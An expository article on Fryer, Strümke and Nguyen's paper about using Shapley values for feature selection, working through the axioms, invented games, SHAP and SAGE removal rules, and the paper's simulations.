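# "Shapley Values for Feature Selection: The Good, the Bad, and the Axioms" by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen

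## What does the paper claim, and what is a Shapley value?

*Shapley Values for Feature Selection: The Good, the Bad, and the Axioms* is a 2021 paper by Daniel Fryer, Inga Strümke and Hien Nguyen. It is about a common way of choosing which input variables to keep in a predictive model, which is to score each variable by its Shapley value and keep the highest scorers. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. It is the only rule for dividing the payoff that satisfies four axioms of fairness, which accounts for much of its reputation in machine learning.

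Fryer and colleagues conclude that the axioms do not guarantee that the Shapley value is suitable for selecting features, and may imply that it is unsuitable. They also conclude that its relevance depends on how the analyst sets up the game, meaning what counts as the payoff and how a model makes predictions when some inputs are missing. They support these conclusions with small invented games and then with simulations.

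"Shapley Values for Feature Selection: The Good, the Bad, and the Axioms" appeared as a preprint on 22 February 2021 and in IEEE Access (volume 9, pages 144352–144360) later that year. Fryer was then at the University of Queensland, Strümke at the research institute Simula in Oslo, and Nguyen at La Trobe University in Melbourne. The three had already worked together on Shapley values, including in *Model independent feature attributions* (2021), which uses them to uncover non-linear dependencies in data.

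### Features as players

A feature is an input variable of a predictive model, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Feature selection means choosing a subset of the available features. The goal may be the most accurate predictions, a small model that a person can read, lower measurement and computing costs, or a description of the process that generated the data. These goals can conflict. If two blood tests carry nearly the same information, a hospital that wants a cheap diagnostic model will keep only one, but a biologist looking for substances related to the disease may want both.

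To turn this into a game, let the features be the players and let N be the full set of them. For every subset S, the evaluation function C(S) gives a number for how good the submodel on S is, that is, the model that uses only the features in S. C might be the share of variance explained, or the accuracy. By convention C of the empty set is 0. The marginal contribution of feature i to a subset S that lacks it is the gain from adding it:

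C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S)

The same feature usually has different marginal contributions to different subsets. It may help a lot on its own and hardly at all once a similar feature is present. The Shapley value φᵢ boils these numbers down to one by taking a weighted average. With d features in all,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weights look arbitrary but have a simple reading. Line the features up in a random order and add them to the model one at a time. The Shapley value of feature i is its average gain at the moment it joins, over all possible orders.

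Suppose there are two features, with scores C(1) = 6, C(2) = 2 and C(1,2) = 10. Feature 1 adds 6 if it joins first and 8 if it joins after feature 2, since the score then rises from 2 to 10. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 7. Feature 2 adds 2 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3.

With three features, each feature can join four subsets of the others. The weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features and 1/3 for the pair, so every subset size gets the same total weight. The number of subsets doubles with each new feature, and an exact calculation for 20 features needs the value of C on more than a million subsets. In practice, analysts estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

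### The four axioms

The axioms are conditions that a fair division of C(N) might reasonably meet.

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full set, so φ₁ + φ₂ + … = C(N). Nothing is left over.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the score gets nothing. If C(S ∪ {i}) = C(S) for every S that excludes i, then φᵢ = 0.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal values. If C(S ∪ {i}) = C(S ∪ {j}) for every S that excludes both i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
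- Additivity: the value in a sum of two games is the sum of the values, so φᵢ(C + C′) = φᵢ(C) + φᵢ(C′).

The preprint has a misprint in the null-player condition. The right-hand side should be C(S), as above and as in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025).

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates it with a classifier and two sets of data points. Shapley values computed on the pooled data equal the sum of the values computed on each set separately. To show this in numbers, we can add a second game to the two-feature game above, with C′(1) = 0, C′(2) = 4 and C′(1,2) = 4. Feature 1 never changes the score in the second game, so it is a null player with value 0, and feature 2 has value 4. In the combined game the scores are 6, 6 and 14. The features are now interchangeable, so symmetry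 and efficiency give each of them 7. Additivity gives the same answer, since 7 + 0 = 7 and 3 + 4 = 7.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. The uniqueness depends on the whole set. Without efficiency, doubling every value would also be acceptable. Without the null-player axiom, so would an equal split, which would give 5 to each feature in the first game. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) states more generally, for a list of three axioms, that for any two of them, some other rule satisfies both and breaks the third. So the theorem justifies choosing Shapley values only if the analyst has a reason to want every axiom.

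### The ranking rule

The procedure that the paper criticises, Algorithm 1 in the preprint, computes the Shapley value of every feature, sorts the features by it, and keeps the k highest. In the first game above, with k = 1, it correctly keeps feature 1, since C(1) is larger than C(2).

Still, the axioms do not cover one step of the rule. They determine how to divide C(N), the score of the model with all the features, but someone selecting k features wants to know which subset of size k has a high score on its own.

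*Shapley values for feature selection* lists several studies that use Shapley values for selection, and two of them help show why people adopted the approach. Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020), in *Interpretable feature subset selection*, set up a game for classifiers that sort cases into two classes. The payoff of a subset is the amount by which it lowers the training error, compared with a classifier that uses no features. They divide that no-feature error equally among the features and keep each feature whose Shapley value is larger than its share. Alternatively, the user chooses how many features to keep, and the method takes that many from the top of the ranking. They argue that the Shapley value is suitable for feature selection because it is "theoretically sound" as a way of allocating costs and captures interactions among features. In their experiments, the scheme did better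 in most cases than two established methods, recursive feature elimination and ReliefF.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2020) make a more practical case in *From explanations to feature selection*. They tested SHAP, a Shapley method for explaining predictions, as a selection tool and found that it beat three commonly used selection algorithms. SHAP also explains the model's decisions, so the same calculation can be used for both selection and explanation. They released a package on PyPI, *SHAP-Selection*, that does both. The use of Shapley values in explanation seems to have led to their use in selection more generally. *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection*, which compares 14 methods, attributes the recent interest partly to their success in explainable AI.

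Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen worry about people inferring that a selection method is suitable because its axioms are sound. Of these two studies, only the one by Tripathi and colleagues clearly makes that inference, though it also reports test results.

### SHAP, SAGE and missing features

The ranking rule leaves the choice of game open, and popular methods use different games. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to explain one prediction at a time. The payoff is the model's output for a particular case, and the Shapley values divide the gap between that output and the model's average output. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. SHAP values are positive for some cases and negative for others, and they cancel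 out over a whole dataset, so analysts who want one score per feature average the absolute values. *Simulated virtual reality experiences for predicting early treatment response in panic disorder*, for example, uses this score, called mean absolute SHAP, to rate its predictors. Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the predictions. It does not use the true outcomes, so a feature that moves predictions in the wrong direction can still score high.

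SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) does use the outcomes. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines the payoff of a subset as the expected loss when the model always predicts its mean, minus the expected loss when it predicts from the features in the subset. SAGE values add up to the reduction in expected loss that the full model achieves. With SAGE, a harmful feature can score below zero.

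Both methods need to know what a model would predict from only some of its features, and most models cannot run with gaps in their input. One solution is to train a separate model on every subset, as Tripathi and colleagues do in their game. It is expensive. The usual alternative keeps a single trained model f and averages its output over possible values of the missing features. There are two main rules for choosing those values:

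- The conditional rule uses values that tend to occur together with the known ones: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. It respects the correlations in the data.
- The marginal rule draws the missing values from the dataset without regard to the known ones: E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. It breaks the correlations, and may combine the height of a basketball player with the weight of a child.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two rules agree only when the features are independent. As an extreme example, suppose feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, with mean zero, and the model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. Under the conditional rule, knowing either feature reveals the other, so they share the credit equally. Under the marginal rule, knowing feature 2 reveals nothing about a missing feature 1, so feature 2 gets zero credit.

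The better answer depends on the question. Someone auditing the model will want to know that it ignores feature 2, while someone studying the data may care that feature 2 is just as informative. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly concludes that neither rule is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

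It is also easy to make the choice without noticing. The original definition of SHAP is conditional, but the SHAP software uses the marginal rule by default, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*. SAGE is also defined conditionally, but its practical algorithm samples from the marginal distribution. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this changes what SAGE values mean, so that they reflect the workings of the model more and the information in each feature less.

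The evaluation function and the removal rule together make up the game formulation, which the paper's second conclusion depends on. Two analysts with the same data and model can both report "the Shapley value" but rank the features differently because they formulated the game differently. The axioms hold in both games, so they give no basis for choosing between the rankings.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen wrote the paper because they thought the field relied too heavily on axiomatic "guarantees". In the preprint, they warn of a risk of "magical thinking", in which a list of agreeable-sounding properties replaces an argument that the method fits the task. According to *Feature Importance* (2023), most papers that use Shapley values do cite the axioms. In the journal abstract, but not the preprint's, Fryer and colleagues write that they do not mean to encourage any use of the Shapley value for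 feature selection, and that they want to clarify the limitations of its current use and demystify the axioms. They also state in the preprint that their study is not exhaustive.

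## How can fair axioms lead to the wrong features?

The Shapley value scores a feature by its average gain across all submodels, but someone selecting features will use only one of them. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen object to this averaging in *Shapley values for feature selection*. In *Feature Importance*, Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman similarly question why anyone should care how a feature behaves in submodels that predict badly, as most do. Fryer and colleagues show what can go wrong using two invented games with three features each.

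### The taxicab game

In the taxicab game, any subset that contains feature 3 scores 10. A subset that contains feature 2 but not feature 3 scores 7, and feature 1 alone scores 3. The features are like three people who live along one road, and a subset's score is like the fare when those people share a taxi home, which depends only on the farthest stop.

With three features, a feature's contribution has weight 1/3 when it joins first or last, and 1/6 when it joins after one particular other feature. These weights give the Shapley values below.

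- Feature 1 gains 3 if it joins first and nothing otherwise. Its value is 3/3 = 1.
- Feature 2 gains 7 if it joins first, 4 if it joins after feature 1, and nothing once feature 3 is in the model. Its value is 7/3 + 4/6 = 3.
- Feature 3 gains 10 if it joins first, 7 after feature 1, 3 after feature 2, and 3 if it joins last. Its value is 10/3 + 7/6 + 3/6 + 3/3 = 6.

The split (1, 3, 6) is hard to improve on for a taxi fare. All three passengers ride the first stretch, which costs 3, so each pays 1 for it. Passengers 2 and 3 split the cost of the second stretch, which is 4, and passenger 3 alone pays 3 for the last stretch.

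This division of credit is an odd guide to selecting features. The model with feature 3 alone already scores 10, and adding features 1 and 2 does not improve it, yet they get 40% of the credit. The null-player axiom does not prevent this, because it applies only to features that add nothing to any subset, and features 1 and 2 improve the models that lack feature 3.

The ranking is still right, so an analyst who keeps only the top feature gets feature 3 and a score of 10. The game is an example of undeserved credit, but it would cause a bad selection only if the analyst kept every feature with a positive value, or took the 3 out of 10 as a reason to pay for measuring feature 2.

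The same pattern can arise in ordinary data. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) describes a chain in which feature 2 is feature 1 plus noise, feature 3 is feature 2 plus more noise, and the target is feature 3 plus more noise again. If every step adds a variance of 1 and the payoff is the variance explained, the features score 1, 2 and 3 on their own. A subset scores as much as its best member, so this is the taxicab game with different fares. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, which gives the first two features 39% of the credit, although they add nothing to a model that already has feature 3.

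### The secret-holder game

In the secret-holder game, Shapley values lead to the wrong choice of features. Feature 1 scores 0 alone. Features 2 and 3 each score 7 alone, and they also score 7 together. Any subset containing feature 1 and at least one other feature scores 10.

Suppose two thermometers always give the same faulty reading, and a separate record gives the size of the fault. The record alone doesn't help predict the temperature, but combined with either thermometer's reading it gives the temperature exactly. If the true temperature has a variance of 10 and the fault is independent of it with a variance of about 4.3, the variance explained by each subset matches the scores in the game. The game can therefore arise from an ordinary model and evaluation function.

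The gains are as follows, with feature 3 the same as feature 2:

| When the feature joins | Weight | Gain from feature 1 | Gain from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 0 | 7 |
| After one other feature | 1/6 for each | 3 after feature 2, 3 after feature 3 | 10 after feature 1, 0 after feature 3 |
| Last | 1/3 | 3 | 0 |

The Shapley values are therefore (2, 4, 4). With k = 2, the ranking rule keeps features 2 and 3, which score 7 together, although features 1 and 2 would have scored 10. Features 2 and 3 both get credit for the same information because each joins before the other in half of the orders. But once one of them is in the model, the other adds nothing, while feature 1 would still add 3.

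A threshold does not help here either. If the no-feature error is 10 units and the scores are the amounts of error removed, the cut-off that Tripathi and colleagues use is 3.33, so their method also keeps features 2 and 3. (In the taxicab game it would correctly keep only feature 3.)

One counterexample is enough to show that the axioms do not guarantee a good selection, but it does not show how often the ranking rule fails on real data. A defender of the rule could also reply that careful analysts remove near-copies of features before ranking.

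### Efficiency and symmetry

Fryer and colleagues argue that some of the axioms work against the goals of feature selection. For example, efficiency ties the values to the full model, but anyone selecting features already suspects that they don't want to use the full model.

In a made-up game with two features, let C(1) = 10, C(2) = 0 and C(1,2) = 8. Adding feature 2 to feature 1 lowers the score, perhaps because the model overfits to feature 2. Feature 1 adds 10 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. Feature 2 adds 0 or −2, so its value is −1. The two values sum to 8, the full model's score, although the best submodel scores 10. The ranking is still correct, and the negative value is a useful warning. But 9 is a strange value for feature 1, because it is neither the 10 that the feature scores alone nor the 8 that it adds to the full model.

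Verdinelli and Wasserman object more generally to efficiency. They see no clear reason why the importance of features should add up to a total, particularly when the features interact.

The symmetry axiom distorts the ranking more. In another illustrative example, a dataset contains two copies of a feature worth 8 and one independent feature worth 2. The copies score 8 alone or together, and either copy scores 10 with the independent feature. Symmetry gives the copies equal credit, so the Shapley values are (4, 4, 2). An analyst who keeps the top two features gets both copies and a score of 8, while one copy and the independent feature would score 10.

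Adding more copies leads to a different mistake. The copies always split the 8 equally, while the independent feature keeps its 2. With five copies, each gets 1.6, so the independent feature ranks first. Someone who selects only the top feature would then get a model that scores 2 instead of one that scores 8. *Feature Importance* gives a similar example where the target depends on one feature and all d features are identical. Each gets 1/d of the credit, so with enough copies the feature that matters looks unimportant.

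Copies can also change the values of other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* shows this in general for a model with features A and B, to which the analyst adds an exact copy of B. The secret-holder game is an example, with feature 3 as the copy of feature 2. Without the copy, feature 1 has a value of 1.5 and feature 2 has a value of 8.5. With it, feature 1 has a value of 2 and the two copies have 4 each. The copy added no information, but it raised feature 1's value and lowered its rank from second to third.

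### Balanced contributions

Fryer and colleagues also discuss a property called balanced contributions, which is enough to determine the Shapley value when combined with efficiency. The economist Roger Myerson stated it in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980). For any two players i and j,

φᵢ(N) − φᵢ(N without j) = φⱼ(N) − φⱼ(N without i)

In words, the presence of player j changes player i's value by exactly as much as the presence of i changes j's.

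We can check this for features 1 and 2 in the secret-holder game. With only features 1 and 3, feature 1 has a value of 1.5. Adding feature 2 raises that value to 2, an increase of 0.5. Without feature 1, features 2 and 3 split a score of 7 equally, so feature 2 has a value of 3.5. Adding feature 1 raises that value to 4, also an increase of 0.5.

By comparison, removing feature 1 from the full model lowers the score from 10 to 7, while removing feature 2 does not lower it. Someone choosing two features needs to see this difference, but the property makes the two features' effects on each other count equally in the Shapley values.

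The property makes sense for people. Myerson connects it with the common idea that two people who cooperate should gain equally from it. He also considers players who threaten to withdraw from all joint plans unless the others meet their demands. Under balanced contributions, any two players can hurt each other equally by leaving, so neither has the stronger threat. Features cannot bargain like this, and Covert and colleagues, discussing other ideas from cooperative game theory, also note that machine learning has no equivalent of a player who refuses to take part.

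### Which assumption is at fault?

If efficiency were the whole problem, dropping it should fix the ranking. We can test this with the Banzhaf value, which satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency. It comes from the study of voting power and averages a feature's marginal contributions, giving every subset the same weight.

In the secret-holder game, each feature can join four subsets, so each subset has a weight of 1/4. Feature 1 gets (0 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25, and features 2 and 3 each get (7 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4.25. The values add up to 10.75 instead of 10, which violates efficiency, but the ranking is as wrong as before. So averaging can mislead even without the efficiency axiom.

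This test is weaker than it looks, however, because the Shapley and Banzhaf values always rank three features the same way, so the Banzhaf value could not have given a better ranking here. In both, the gap between two features is half the difference between their scores alone, plus half the difference between their scores alongside the third feature. For features 2 and 1, the gap is (7 − 0)/2 + (7 − 10)/2 = 2, which matches both the Shapley values (4 and 2) and the Banzhaf values (4.25 and 2.25).

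A stronger test changes the weights more drastically. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) gives up efficiency and allows different weights for different subset sizes, partly because gains in large subsets can carry more signal. The extreme case puts all the weight on the gain from joining last, which is the leave-one-out score that Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer in a modified form. The secret-holder values then become (3, 0, 0). An analyst keeping two features would correctly take feature 1 and either of the others, but one keeping a single feature would take feature 1, which scores 0 by itself. If all the weight goes on joining first, the values are (0, 7, 7), which lead the analyst to the best single feature but also to the wrong pair, features 2 and 3.

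No other weights get both right, as long as the score satisfies symmetry. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so they must have equal scores. If feature 1 scores below them, the top two are features 2 and 3, which is the wrong pair. If feature 1 scores above them, it is the top single feature, which is also wrong. If all three tie, the choice depends on how the tie is broken. The same argument applies to any symmetric score that an analyst calculates once and then uses to pick the top k, whether or not the score is an average.

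Symmetry also limits how marginal contributions can be averaged. As *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains, a weighted average of marginal contributions satisfies the null-player axiom and additivity whatever the weights are, but symmetry forces the weights to depend only on the size of the subset. Without symmetry, an analyst could put all the weight on one order of adding features. In the secret-holder game, the order 2, 1, 3 gives gains of 7, 3 and 0, and the top k features are correct for every k. But the analyst would have to find the right order first.

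Stepwise selection starts with the best single feature and then repeatedly adds whichever feature helps most given the ones already chosen. In the secret-holder game, it would take feature 2 or 3 and then feature 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that this procedure also uses marginal contributions, and questions whether averaging them over all possible orders, as Shapley values do, is a sensible summary. However, if two features are useless separately but powerful together, stepwise selection may never add either of them.

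Feature selection has a more permissive version of symmetry. Covert and colleagues examined several explanation methods that return a subset of features instead of a score for each one. They found that if two features make identical contributions and the best subset contains one of them, swapping it for the other gives an equally good subset. The method may therefore choose either feature and leave out the other, whereas the Shapley axiom requires equal credit for both. They also found a version of the null-player axiom, in which some best subset leaves out any feature that never contributes. But they say these methods "do not seem to satisfy" anything like efficiency or additivity. That remark is tentative and concerns methods for explaining predictions. It probably applies to selection too, since Covert and colleagues also observe that the same optimisation problems become ordinary feature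 selection when the payoff is a model's loss on a whole dataset.

The remaining axiom, additivity, also has critics. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms, because the sum of two games does not mean much. The paper also considers a rule without additivity, which gives nothing to null players and splits the total equally among everyone else. In both games above, this rule would give each feature 3.33, so it could not rank them. For a linear model, it would give equal credit to every feature that affects the prediction. Shapley values are therefore informative about linear models because they satisfy additivity.

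Shapley values can be just as uninformative about other models. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with mean zero. In each case, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. If there are two features with values 10 and 0.5, the prediction is 5 and each gets 2.5. Equal shares may disappoint someone who wants an explanation of the prediction, but they seem fine for selection here, since a model that lacks either feature can only predict zero. So the example is a better argument against Shapley values as explanations than against the ranking rule.

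### Dividing credit and choosing features

A defender can say that Shapley designed the axioms for dividing credit, that his formula does this well, and that it shouldn't be blamed for failing to select the best features. Covert and colleagues similarly prefer the Shapley value for explanation because it divides the full model's score among all the features while reflecting how they interact. They object that selection methods tend to pick only one of several correlated features, which could mislead a user about the others. But the hospital with two similar blood tests wants a method that picks only one.

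The averaging is sometimes reasonable too. If the hospital does not know which test results will be available for a given patient, the features that look redundant in the taxicab game are useful backups, and a feature's average gain over many submodels is close to what the hospital wants to know.

But anyone who makes this defence accepts what Fryer and colleagues set out to show, that a fair division of credit need not lead to a good subset. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reaches the same view about using Shapley values to choose training data points. It notes that a fair score is not sufficient for good selection, but still considers fairness desirable because it keeps poor data from being selected on an inflated score. An analyst who ranks features by Shapley value therefore needs some other reason to expect a good model, such as results on held-out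 data. The experiments by Tripathi and colleagues and by Marcílio-Jr and Eler provide more relevant evidence, which the two games do not refute, but the axioms do not make that evidence any stronger.

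## What did the simulations find?

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen run four simulations, in which they generate data and look at how Shapley values rank the features. Two are versions of the secret-holder and taxicab games, for which they had chosen the score of every subset by hand. The other two come from Ma and Tourani (2020), who asked in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* whether it is safe to remove a feature with a low Shapley value.

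Ma and Tourani compare rankings with the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that contains all the information the full set has about the target. If the learning algorithm is flexible enough, and the evaluation function is highest only when the model gets the probabilities right, the Markov boundary is also the smallest set that predicts as well as all the features together. A good ranking for feature selection should therefore put the boundary features above the rest.

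### Experiment 1: a redundant feature ranks first

The first experiment has three independent features, X1, X2 and X3. The target Y is their sum plus noise, and a fourth feature, Z, is the same sum plus separate noise. Each X feature and each noise term has a variance of 4. Z is a rough estimate of the sum, so it is useful to a model that lacks some of the X features. It is redundant once the model has all three, because its noise is unrelated to the noise in Y. The Markov boundary of Y is X1, X2 and X3.

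Ma and Tourani use the share of variance explained by a linear regression as the evaluation function:

| X features in the model | Without Z | With Z | Gain from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Two | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| All three | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

Each subset size has the same total weight, so Z's Shapley value is the average of the last column, 49/192 or about 0.255. The rest of the 3/4 splits equally among the three X features, at 95/576 or about 0.165 each, so Z ranks first even though it is the only redundant feature.

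An analyst who keeps the top three features gets Z and two of the X features, which explain 62.5% of the variance, while the three X features would explain 75%. Repeatedly dropping the lowest-ranked feature doesn't help, because the first one dropped would be an X feature. That lowers the explained variance, so an analyst who stops at the first loss would keep all four features.

The ranking is right for smaller models, though. Z is the best single feature, and Z with one X feature explains 58% of the variance, compared with 50% for two X features. Z is redundant only when the model can include all three other features.

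Fryer and colleagues drew a million samples from this setup and fitted an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees. Mean absolute SHAP was 1.4 for Z and 1.1 for each X feature, so it also wrongly ranked Z above the X features. SAGE was 1 for Z and 4 for each X feature, which matches the order implied by the Markov boundary.

### Why did SAGE succeed?

The removal rule seems to explain more of the difference between SAGE and mean absolute SHAP than the fact that only SAGE uses the true outcomes. We can check this by calculating each method's result for an ideal model, which predicts X1 + X2 + X3 and ignores Z.

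With squared error as the loss, SAGE divides the reduction in mean squared error among the features. Under the conditional rule, the model can still estimate the sum from Z alone, and each subset's payoff is the share of variance it explains times 16, the variance of Y. The SAGE values are therefore 16 times the Shapley values above, and Z ranks first. Under the marginal rule, adding Z to a subset does not change the model's predictions, while adding any X feature reduces the mean squared error by 4.

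The same can be done for mean absolute SHAP:

| | Z | Each X feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, as reported | 1 | 4 |
| SAGE, ideal model, conditional rule | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| SAGE, ideal model, marginal rule | 0 | 4 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, as reported | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, ideal model, conditional rule | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, ideal model, marginal rule | 0 | 1.6 |

The reported SAGE values look like the marginal ones, which fits SAGE's use of marginal sampling in practice. Covert and colleagues show that, with this sampling, a feature the model ignores always gets zero. Z probably got 1 instead of 0 because the fitted model was not ideal. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so Z is a convenient shortcut for the sum of the other three.

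The reported SHAP values are closer to the conditional ones. The preprint does not give the SHAP setting, but SHAP has a version for tree models, TreeSHAP. It fills in missing features using the training cases that reached each branch of a tree, a rule that Covert and colleagues list separately in *Explaining by Removing* as "tree distribution". This rule preserves some of the correlations, which would explain why Z came first if Fryer and colleagues used TreeSHAP.

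The experiment mostly compares removal rules. If the rules were swapped, SHAP would succeed and SAGE would fail with an ideal model. This supports the paper's conclusion that the game formulation is important, but it is weak evidence for preferring SAGE to SHAP.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* has a simpler example of SAGE crediting a redundant feature under the conditional rule. Two features have a correlation of 0.6, and the target depends only on the first. The second still gets a positive score, which is 18% of the total credit if the model is ideal and the target has no noise.

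The marginal rule gives zero to features that the model ignores, so redundant features get zero only if the model has learned to ignore them. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) shows that when a model is not optimal, the marginal submodel scores used to build SAGE values can be non-zero even for a feature unrelated to the target. *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (2023) rejects marginal sampling for inference about the process that generated the data, because it can create unrealistic combinations of values.

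SAGE's ranking is also worse than SHAP's for very small models. Someone using it to choose a single feature would keep one of the X features, which explains 25% of the variance, whereas Z alone explains 56%.

### Experiment 2: features that matter together

In the second experiment, two features are separately almost useless for predicting the target but very useful together. The features, X1 and X2, are each 0 or 1, and the target Y is usually 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. This is close to the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or") with the outputs reversed. The probability that Y is 1 is 0.9 when the features are equal, 0.15 when only X1 is 1, and 0.05 when only X2 is 1.

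The redundant feature, again called Z here, takes four equally likely values, one for each combination of X1 and X2. Z influences X1 and X2, and each matches its value in that combination with a probability of 95%. Z therefore carries nearly all the information in both features but adds nothing to a model that already has them. The Markov boundary is X1 and X2.

Ma and Tourani score each subset by the accuracy of the best possible classifier. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Either X feature alone gives 52.5%, Z alone gives about 82%, Z with one X feature gives 86%, and X1 with X2 gives 90%. (Their paper prints 0.0525 for a single X feature, which must be 0.525.) Z's Shapley value is 0.22, the average of its gains when it joins first (about 0.32), second (0.335) and last (0). X1 and X2, which form the Markov boundary, get 0.09 each, so the redundant feature Z gets more credit than both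 of them combined.

As before, the ranking selects the right feature when k = 1. When k = 2, it selects Z and one X feature, and accuracy is 4 percentage points lower than with the best pair.

The results from fitted models follow the pattern of the first experiment. Fryer and colleagues report mean absolute SHAP values of 1.43 for Z and 0.50 and 0.40 for the two X features, and SAGE values of 0.0003 for Z and 0.0797 and 0.0787 for the X features. The removal rule can account for SAGE's success here too. For an ideal model under squared loss, the conditional rule would give about 0.079 to Z and 0.041 to each X feature, while the marginal rule would give 0 and 0.081. The reported SAGE values closely match those from the marginal rule.

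An analyst who used this SAGE ranking to pick a single feature would choose X1 or X2. Either one alone predicts barely better than a coin toss, while Z alone predicts correctly 82% of the time.

Fryer and colleagues also varied the probabilities in this example, using a parameter ℓ. (Some appear in the preprint as ℓ − 1, which would be negative, so they must be 1 − ℓ.) Ma and Tourani's setup lets us calculate how far the problem extends. Suppose X1 and X2 each fail to match Z with probability p, which is 5% in the original. Z gets more credit than X1 and X2 combined if p is below about 8%, and it still ranks first if p is below about 18%. The failure therefore occurs over a range of probabilities, but only when Z is a fairly accurate summary of the other two features.

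### When redundant features rank lower

In both experiments, the redundant feature becomes redundant only when a model has several other features at once. Ma and Tourani also have a more reassuring result, their Theorem 7, for a feature that a single other feature makes redundant. If feature i adds no information about the target once feature j is known, but j still adds information once i is known, then j has the larger Shapley value. (The printed theorem names the same feature twice, but the proof makes the direction clear.)

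The proof compares the two features across every subset S that lacks both. The difference between their Shapley values is a weighted sum of the terms

C(S ∪ {j}) − C(S ∪ {i})

Adding i to a model that already has S and j does not improve it, so C(S ∪ {j}) equals the score with both features. If the model has S and i, adding j may still improve it. No term is then negative, and at least one is positive. In the chain that Zheng and Raskutti use, for example, each feature is redundant given the next, and the Shapley values rise along the chain.

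This proof assumes that i stays redundant when the model has features besides j, which does not follow from i being redundant given j alone. For example, a model of temperature might have three features: the month, a faulty thermometer's reading and a record of the size of the fault. Given only the month, the record adds no information about the temperature, so by the theorem it should rank below the month. But the record is valuable alongside the reading. If the month explains 10% of the variance in temperature, and the fault is independent of both and has the same variance as the temperature, the record's Shapley value is 0.24 and the month's is 0.05.

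With the stronger assumption, the theorem is sound and useful. It covers a feature that is just a noisier version of another, as in the example with a correlation of 0.6. Such a feature may get undeserved credit, but it will not displace the better version.

### The secret-holder and taxicab data

For the secret-holder game, Fryer and colleagues varied two parameters of the simulated data, t1 and t2, and generated 6,561 data sets of 1,000 samples each. At t1 = 2 and t2 = 2.2, the preprint reports Shapley values of 0.50 for X1, 0.52 for X2 and 0.51 for X3. (This value of t2 is outside the stated grid, which runs only from −2 to 2.) X1 is the secret holder and belongs in the best pair, but the ranking rule would leave it out. SHAP and SAGE also rank it last.

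The differences between these values are as small as the sampling noise in 1,000 samples, so their order could be due to chance. Calculating the values from the underlying distribution, which has no sampling noise, gives about 0.46, 0.50 and 0.50. X1 is still last, so noise doesn't explain the mistake. Choosing the wrong pair lowers the score by only 0.07 out of 1.52, or about 5%, compared with 30% in the invented game.

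One likely reason SAGE failed this time is that the marginal rule does not help with this kind of feature. For an ideal linear model under squared loss, a feature's marginal SAGE value is its weight in the model times its covariance with the target. In the first experiment, this gives 1 × 4 for each X feature and 0 × 12 for Z. In the secret-holder game with two thermometers, the record of the fault has a large weight but no covariance with the temperature, so its SAGE value is also 0. The SAGE values of the two identical readings total 10, however the model divides the weight between them. So a feature that is necessary for the model's predictions can get the same score as one the model does not use. The simulated data may differ from this example in detail, but the ranking was the same.

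The taxicab simulation gave Shapley values of 70, 151 and 325. As in the invented game, the first two features together get about 40% of the credit, and the ranking is correct. The preprint's numbers aren't quite consistent. The Shapley values correspond to scores of 210, 371 and 546, but the stated parameters imply scores of about 174, 299 and 401. The printed values would fit a target with an average of about 23.6 instead of the stated 20. The mismatch does not affect the order of the features or the argument.

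### How much do the results show?

Fryer and colleagues did not run SHAP or SAGE on the taxicab data. On the other three simulations, mean absolute SHAP failed every time, and SAGE passed two. This is a poor record for SHAP, but an analyst cannot estimate how often to expect such failures from three tests that were all designed to be difficult. SAGE's two passes are not independent evidence, since the same removal rule seems to account for both.

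All the data were synthetic. Ma and Tourani describe their theorems as "possibility results proven by examples", and leave open how Shapley-based selection compares with other methods.

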